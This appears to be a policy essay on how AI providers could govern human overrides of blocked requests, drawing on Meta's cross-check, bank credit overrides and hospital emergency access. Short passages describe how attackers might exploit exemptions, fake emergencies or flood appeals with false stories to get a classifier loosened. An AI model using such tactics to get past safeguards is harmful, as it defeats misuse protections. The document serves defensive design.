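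Some people can get favourable treatment without deception or bribery because the company already wants to please them. Facebook's cross-check programme began as a quality check on decisions about high-profile accounts, according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Lets ‘Whitelist’ VIPs Break All of Its Posting Rules, Report Says*. That aim was reasonable, given how many mistakes moderation can produce at scale. Meta later made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million daily mistakes, some of which could remove journalists' reports from war zones.

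The Independent reported that cross-check covered nearly 5.8 million users by 2020. The Daily Beast, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, said that staff never reviewed most of the posts that were supposed to get a second look.

After the Journal exposed the programme in 2021, Meta asked the Oversight Board to examine it. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* describes how the programme worked in 2022. If a listed user's post seemed to break the rules, Meta left it up and could review it up to four more times. As soon as one reviewer found no violation, the process stopped and the post stayed up.

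Under that design, extra reviews make the outcome more lenient, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of posts that break the rules, and their judgements are independent. Then 10% of those posts would survive after one further review, and 34% after four. Requiring two reviewers to agree before they release a blocked AI request makes wrongful releases less likely.

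The reviews were also slow. Meta's target for the first review was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but a final decision took more than five days on average. Decisions took about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta said that a post gets most of its views while it is fresh, so removing a harmful post after a week or two prevents little of the harm.

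The Journal reported that the Brazilian footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person without their consent. People viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it, and Meta blamed the delay on a backlog of reviews. The normal penalty was to disable the account, but Meta only removed the content. It later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook. The Board did not establish a link between the deal and the light penalty, but a company has a conflict of interest when it negotiates with someone it also polices.

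The Board concluded that cross-check served business interests more directly than human rights. The United States and Canada, which brought in the most revenue per person, had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but supplied 42% of the posts reviewed under the list. A business could qualify by spending or earning enough on Meta's services, but journalists and human rights defenders had no clear way to apply.

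Meta defended the programme by citing the share of flagged posts that reviewers found acceptable, which ranged from 30% to 90% over different periods. At 90% the list mostly protected harmless posts, but at 30% most of the posts it kept up broke the rules. The share is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a single lenient reviewer could clear a post. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it checked whether the final decisions were right.

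From 2021, an algorithm also selected some ordinary users' posts for a second review, and staff judged 70–80% of those they reviewed to be acceptable. But staff reviewed prominent users' posts first, and if they didn't get to an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta removed it without the second review.

### How the exceptions multiplied

Most additions to the list were probably defensible individually, since charities, politicians and advertisers all suffer when Meta wrongly removes their posts. But Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake, so a person's ability to cause trouble became a reason to protect them. Employees who added a celebrity might avoid an angry call, while people who saw the celebrity's harmful posts did not know the list was involved.

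Narrow exemptions could also accumulate into broad ones. Meta used "technical corrections", each of which automatically exempted one account from enforcement of one rule. This makes sense for a reputable publisher whose frequent posts keep triggering the spam filter. But different teams gave the same accounts different corrections, and Meta admitted that it had inadvertently exempted some accounts from many kinds of enforcement.

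The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, declined five and said it would study one. It promised to clear the backlog and said it already removed some of the most severe posts before their reviews finished. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly because doing so might attract attackers and false reports. That concern is fair for individual names but doesn't justify withholding totals. Meta later said limits on its data teams prevented it from sharing how many accounts it had added to the lists.

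The reforms had some effect. The Hill's *Meta cuts list of users exempt from content moderation in half* (2023) reported that Meta had cut its list of exempt users by 55% and cleared the backlog. For 90% of review jobs, the time to a decision fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. The 96% figure excludes the other 10% of jobs, which may include the worst delays.

Late in 2024, Meta began to expand cross-check again to reduce mistaken removals. It moved its regional teams to final reviews, which left them no time to look regularly for people who deserved to be on the list. In March 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board how to cover more users (Turner, 2025, *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). It then invested in a system that adds reviews based on factors such as how widely a post is spreading and how much harm it could do. This system is fairer than a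 list of names, though reviewers still need enough time.

### What made these powers easy to capture

Five weaknesses recur in these cases:

| Weakness | Example | Defence | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people hold the power | Various Meta teams could tag accounts for protection | Meta limited the creation of new tags | Meta says this reduced the risk of unnecessary tags |
| The power reaches too far | Twitter's tools could take over any account | The New York regulator proposed special supervision | Unclear |
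| Identity checks are weak | Instagram's recovery system gave accounts to hackers | Multi-factor authentication | Largely effective, according to the attackers |
| Staff have to act fast | Meta added accounts to cross-check during fast-moving events | Yearly audits and quality checks | Unclear |
| Nobody reviews exceptions later | Meta had no general criteria for removing accounts from cross-check until 2022 | Removal criteria, audits and a one-year expiry for most categories | The list of exempt users shrank by 55% |

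The number of people with override authority matters because an attacker needs to deceive or bribe only one of them. Suppose each support agent has a 0.5% chance of being deceived or bribed in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that this happens to at least one agent that year is about 10% with 20 agents and more than 99% with 1,000. A company with a large support staff should therefore assume that someone will be deceived or bribed, and limit what any one person can do.

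Limiting how many accounts a person can reach is only a partial safeguard. The thieves who targeted Coinbase took records on less than 1% of its monthly customers, yet the company expected to lose at least 1,500 times as much as the Twitter hackers gained.

The Board wanted more than one employee to approve each addition to the list. Meta rejected this because it would take staff away from urgent cases, a real trade-off between oversight and speed. In late 2024, Meta was still looking for ways to track how, when and why its teams tagged accounts. Without such a record, even a yearly audit may not reveal that an employee added a friend.

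Attackers could also exploit AI exemptions, as Helton's ransomware test suggested. Favouritism would be harder to spot. If a large customer complained often enough, staff might widen its exemption one task at a time, each time for a good reason, as Meta's teams did with technical corrections. An auditor who checked each decision separately might find nothing wrong, so someone would also need to review everything the exemption now allowed.

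## Controls on overrides and how a provider could divide the authority

Some staff with override authority will be deceived or make mistakes, so a provider needs a way to find bad overrides afterwards. Banks and hospitals have long done this. Banks let staff overrule credit-scoring software, but record each override and later check whether the borrower repaid. Hospitals let staff open restricted patient records in an emergency, then review the access.

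### How banks track overrides

A bank that scores loan applications sets a cutoff score, and its software recommends approving anyone who reaches it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, uses the term "low-side override" for staff approving an applicant below the cutoff and "high-side override" for staff rejecting one above it. The low-side override rate is the share of applicants below the cutoff whom staff approved.

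The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) also sorts overrides by reason. In an informational override, the bank has learned something that the score leaves out. A policy override follows a special rule for one type of application, and an intuitional override is based on someone's judgement. An AI provider could use the same labels. Releasing a blocked request after phoning the user's client would be an informational override, while releasing it because the reviewer found the user convincing would be an intuitional one. If most of the bad releases were intuitional, the provider could stop allowing intuitional overrides.

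The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, recommends a test of low-side overrides, in which staff approve applicants who scored below the cutoff. Staff who choose well should pick the best of the applicants just below the cutoff, so those borrowers should default less often than the ones who barely passed. OCC's *Credit Card Lending* gives an invented example that seems to assume a cutoff of 650. Staff approved 72 of the 572 applicants below it, a low-side rate of about 13%. They fail the test because 8% of the loans to people who scored 625–649 went bad, compared with 5% for scores of 650–674.

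Banks typically break these results down by reason, sales channel, score band and the analyst who approved the loan. The breakdown can reveal a careless analyst whose mistakes would not show up in the bank's average. It can also reveal discrimination, which the OCC warns may cause a high number of overrides.

Because of the selection problem, the bank can't test its high-side overrides in the same way. Similarly, an AI provider could track the accounts it restores but not the ones it keeps closed. It could get some of the missing evidence by restoring a small random sample of accounts banned for minor violations and monitoring their activity.

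The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD and LGD estimation* (2017) let staff raise a model's estimate of risk as far as they like, but require the bank to limit how far they can lower it. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks is stricter and doesn't let staff lower a rating at all. Banks also have to record the date of each override, the reason, and who made and approved it, choosing the reason from a preset list where possible. A list makes reasons easy to count, but Home Office caseworkers often picked "not listed", so a provider should require anyone who chooses that option to give the reason in a sentence.

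### What an override rate can reveal

It is hard to say how many overrides are too many. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, suggests basing the limit on how often a bank's credit-rating model is wrong, which the bank can estimate from how well the model separates good borrowers from bad ones. If staff override more often than that, either they are changing correct ratings or the model is worse than the bank believed, and either problem needs fixing. A rate below the limit is less informative, because staff may be missing mistakes or the model may be better than expected.

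Suppose an AI provider's tests suggest that 30% of the bans users appeal were wrong, but reviewers reverse 45% of them. Then either at least a third of the reversals were mistaken, or the tests missed many wrongful bans. The provider would have to run the tests on appealed bans, because those probably differ from bans that users don't appeal.

FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007) warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cutoff, though the rate may reasonably rise for a while after a bank introduces a new system. FDIC examiners also look into banks that report almost no exceptions, because the policy may be too vague for anyone to break. At an AI company, an override rate near zero could mean that reviewers are afraid to disagree with the classifier.

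Bank staff often override software ratings. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, examined 37,449 ratings of business borrowers at a large US bank between 2010 and 2018. Software rated each borrower from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest), and a manager could then change the rating. The most common rating was 9. Among the loans that started at 9 and ended within two steps of it, managers left 63% unchanged, rated 26% riskier and 11% safer. Some of the variation came from differences between individual managers.

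Fewer than 1% of those loans defaulted, so the researchers did not try to judge whether the changes were right. Other evidence is mildly discouraging. Brown and colleagues, cited by Tasche, concluded that loan officers' widespread use of discretion may not make their assessments more accurate. In a sample of nearly half a million loans, *Gender and Credit Risk* found that female loan officers followed the system's recommendations more often than men did, and had about 15% fewer delinquent loans at the same risk score. That is consistent with many overrides being mistakes, but the women may also have differed from the men in other ways.

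Even so, lenders see some value in human judgement. *The value of Man in AI and Man* describes a Chinese lender that let AI decide alone from 2021 until mid-2023, then allowed loan officers to overrule its rejections. The lender wanted to reach more clients, including those whose strengths might not show up in the data.

### Keeping sales staff out of the decision

At the bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied, the managers who could change ratings did not look for new business. The bank judged the managers on risk and the loan officers on how many deals they made.

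Good evidence supports this separation. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes an experiment in which a bank paid some loan officers according to how much they lent. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 24%, although the approved borrowers looked no different on paper. The officers seem to have ignored warning signs that the paperwork didn't record.

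Removing the override would not have solved this. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) analysed almost 250,000 loan applications and found that officers paid by volume manipulated ratings even when the software calculated them from hard data alone. Ontario's caseworkers similarly altered their entries, though mostly out of sympathy.

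An AI provider should therefore keep account managers out of decisions about their own customers' blocks. It should also be careful about rating support agents on customer satisfaction, because the easiest way to satisfy a blocked user is to lift the block.

### Emergency access in hospitals

A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for permission to read the patient's records. Many hospitals therefore allow "break-the-glass" access. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes it, the clinician overrides the normal restriction and must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later.

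This arrangement can become less effective if staff use it too often. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which some 12,000 staff, or about 45% of all users, authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records. Most of them were probably doing their jobs, and the normal permissions may have been too narrow for the way they worked. But when emergency access becomes routine, it is hard to spot an employee who is snooping. At five minutes each, checking one access to each of those 50,000 records would take more than 4,000 hours.

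*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports that the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees over seven months in 2018 for opening the records of patients they were not treating. Some of them received an email the same night saying that the centre had identified the access and that it violated the patient's privacy. An AI provider that audited its overrides once a year would respond to misuse far more slowly.

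Break-the-glass access works because the hospital knows who its staff are and can discipline them. An AI provider knows much less about most of its users, so it could not safely let them release their own blocked requests by giving a reason. It could offer something similar to organisations that already have an exemption. An approved tester whose request was unexpectedly blocked could release it once, and the provider and the tester's employer would both receive a notice. This should cover only requests where a single bad answer would do limited harm.

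### Alerts that clinicians learn to dismiss

Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and usually lets them override the warnings. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

Many of these overrides are sensible, for example when a patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode about half of the alerts, but that only roughly half of those overrides were appropriate.

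Suppose 5 of every 100 alerts concern a real danger. A doctor who dismisses all 100 unread is right about 95 of them and saves a lot of time. Nothing in the doctor's daily experience discourages the habit until a patient is harmed.

People who review AI blocks could fall into the same habit. Frequent false alarms can teach them to distrust the classifier, which is the opposite of automation bias. If a classifier has a wide safety margin, a reviewer may release hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one arrives. The habit raises b in the break-even rule (the chance of releasing misuse), even if nobody tells the reviewer a convincing lie. Planted test cases would help to detect this, but the best remedy is to reduce the classifier's false alarms, since reviewers take warnings more seriously when they are often right.

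### One way to divide the authority

The table sets out one proposal for an AI provider. The evidence supports basing authority on how much harm a mistake could do, but the time limits are rough judgements that no company has tested.

| Decision | Who decides | Second approval | How long the override lasts | What the provider logs | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-harm block, such as a marketing email mistaken for spam | Support agent | None | One conversation | Type of block, reason, agent, account | A senior agent |
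| Dual-use work, such as an exploit for a client's security test | Safety specialist, after confirming the job with the client | A second specialist, who does not see the first decision | The length of the job, up to 30 days | The same, plus the evidence and the model's answers | A specialist who took no part |
| Account ban | Appeals reviewer who took no part in the ban | Only if the ban was for serious misuse | Indefinitely, with closer monitoring for 90 days | Reason for the ban, new evidence, any later violations | An outside body, for established accounts |
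| Gravest categories, such as requests that could help someone make a biological weapon | Nobody can release a single request, but senior leaders can propose a narrower rule | A board committee, after outside experts test the new rule | Until a review within six months | Test results, reasons, dissenting opinions | Outside experts, who can review the rule but not release a request |

The provider's policy team would decide in advance which requests belong in which row, so a support agent couldn't release exploit code by calling it low-harm. Existing exemption schemes would still handle most regular security work. The second row is for people who have no exemption, or whose exemption doesn't cover an unusual job.

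Safeguards would be easier to tighten than to loosen. Any safety specialist could suspend an account at once, but the suspension would lapse after 14 days unless a second person confirmed it. Restrictions that a government demands should also expire unless officials provide evidence for renewing them, because Fable 5's users lost access for more than two weeks over a bypass that turned out to add little danger.

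The main objection to the first row is that it wastes money. A user can often rephrase a harmless request in less time than an agent takes to read it, and if the classifier keeps blocking harmless marketing emails, the provider should fix the classifier. The objection is strong, and the best reply is that agents' releases cheaply show the provider which blocks need fixing. A provider could limit how many releases each agent makes and end agents' authority to release a type of block once it has corrected the rule.

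The objection to requiring confirmation for dual-use work is that it takes time and favours people with clients. A tester on a two-week contract might lose several days waiting. Someone testing their own website could prove they control it in minutes by adding a code from the provider. That doesn't help an independent researcher who studies a company's product without its cooperation, even though such research can protect the public. The proposal would leave that researcher with the public model or the lower exemption tiers.

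The account ban row depends on an outside body that would need to read private conversations. Users could consent to share their own, but these may contain other people's secrets. A provider might also refuse to hand over its evidence, as platforms often did in cases before Appeals Centre Europe. Unless the law requires providers to cooperate, this part of the proposal might achieve little.

Following the last row could do serious harm in an emergency. During a disease outbreak, a virologist might urgently need an answer that the safeguard blocks, and a rule change could take weeks. But an impostor would also claim an emergency, and no reviewer has shown the accuracy needed to approve individual releases at this level. A provider could reduce the harm by agreeing in advance with a few public laboratories on how they would get supervised access. Other users whom the classifier wrongly blocks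 would still have to wait for a better rule.

### How many overrides to audit

Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 overrides in a month, 10 of them are bad, and an auditor checks 100 chosen at random. Each bad override has about a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the auditor misses all 10 is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the chance of finding at least one is about 65%. If the auditor checks 300, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

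Even an audit of 300 overrides finds only three of the 10 bad ones on average, so it can show that something is wrong but misses most of the bad overrides. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every bad override in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, which is plausible when a forged contract has already fooled a specialist, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 40% with 100 checks and 80% with 300.

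The provider should therefore check every override where a mistake could do a lot of harm, and sample the rest. It could also examine suspicious patterns more closely, such as a reviewer approving one customer's requests unusually often. Some of the checks should still be random, because a corrupt reviewer who knows which patterns the provider looks for can avoid them.

### Measuring consistency between reviewers

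An audit can find bad overrides, but it doesn't show whether a user's result depends on which reviewer they get. To measure this, a provider can have two reviewers decide the same appeals without seeing each other's decisions.

Suppose that two reviewers each grant 20% of 200 appeals and agree on 170 of them. Agreement of 85% sounds good, but two people who granted 20% of appeals at random would often agree too. They would both grant 4% of the appeals (0.2 × 0.2) and both refuse 64% (0.8 × 0.8), for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement above chance with the most there could have been:

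(0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here, where kappa was 0.53, each reviewer granted 40 appeals, but only 25 of them were the same. So 15 of the 40 users who won with either reviewer would have lost with the other.

Kappa depends on how often reviewers say yes, so a provider should be careful when comparing it across different kinds of appeal. If both reviewers had granted half of the appeals and still agreed on 170, kappa would have been 0.70. Kappa also measures only consistency. Two reviewers who refuse every appeal agree perfectly, even if some of those refusals are wrong.

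Blind double review also improves decisions directly if a third reviewer settles the disagreements. The second review has to be blind because a reviewer who sees the first decision may simply follow it. At ten minutes per appeal, a second review of 5% of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 would take about 3,300 hours, the work of roughly four full-time staff.

### Published precedents

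When a third reviewer settles a disagreement, the decision would make a good precedent. A provider could publish a short, anonymous summary of the facts, the decision and the reason for it. Later reviewers would have to follow the precedent or explain why their case was different. Users could also learn from these summaries what evidence to send. A recruiter, for example, might read that the provider restored another recruiter's account after seeing proof of a registered business.

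Attackers would read the same accounts. The provider could limit the risk by publishing what kind of evidence it accepts while keeping secret how it checks that evidence. An attacker would learn very little from "We restored the account after the client confirmed the test", because they would still need a real client to confirm it. A description of which phrases convinced a reviewer would be much more useful to them.

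If the first reviewer to see a new kind of case gets it wrong, everyone who follows that precedent will repeat the mistake. Each precedent should therefore expire after perhaps a year unless somebody has checked it against what happened later.

### Turning repeated overrides into a better rule

Bank regulators treat frequent overrides as a reason to change the model or the policy behind it. The EBA requires banks to set a maximum override rate for each model and to improve the model when the number of overrides is high. The OCC notes that an override suggests the model may lack important information. Robodebt had no comparable rule requiring changes to the scheme when tribunal members cancelled a large number of debts.

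An AI provider could adopt a similar trigger. For example, it could review a safeguard whenever staff lifted 20 blocks for the same reason within a month. The team in charge of the classifier would then have 30 days to correct it or explain in writing why it should stay as it is. If the team corrected the classifier, it would also find other users with the same problem and restore their access without waiting for them to appeal.

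Repeated overrides can follow an unwritten rule. When Harding and Vasconcelos trained software on the information available to the bank's managers, it reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. Most of what looked like personal judgement therefore followed a pattern, much of which the bank could have built into its scorecard. But the software would have learned the managers' mistakes along with their insights. A provider should find out why reviewers release a certain kind of request before training the classifier to do the same.

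Attackers could also try to get a rule loosened. If they submitted twenty false stories about the same kind of request from different accounts, the provider might conclude that the rule was too strict. The loosened rule would then let through every later request of that kind without review. Before loosening a classifier, the provider should confirm that the released requests came from unrelated users whose stories it had verified, and test the new version on known misuse.
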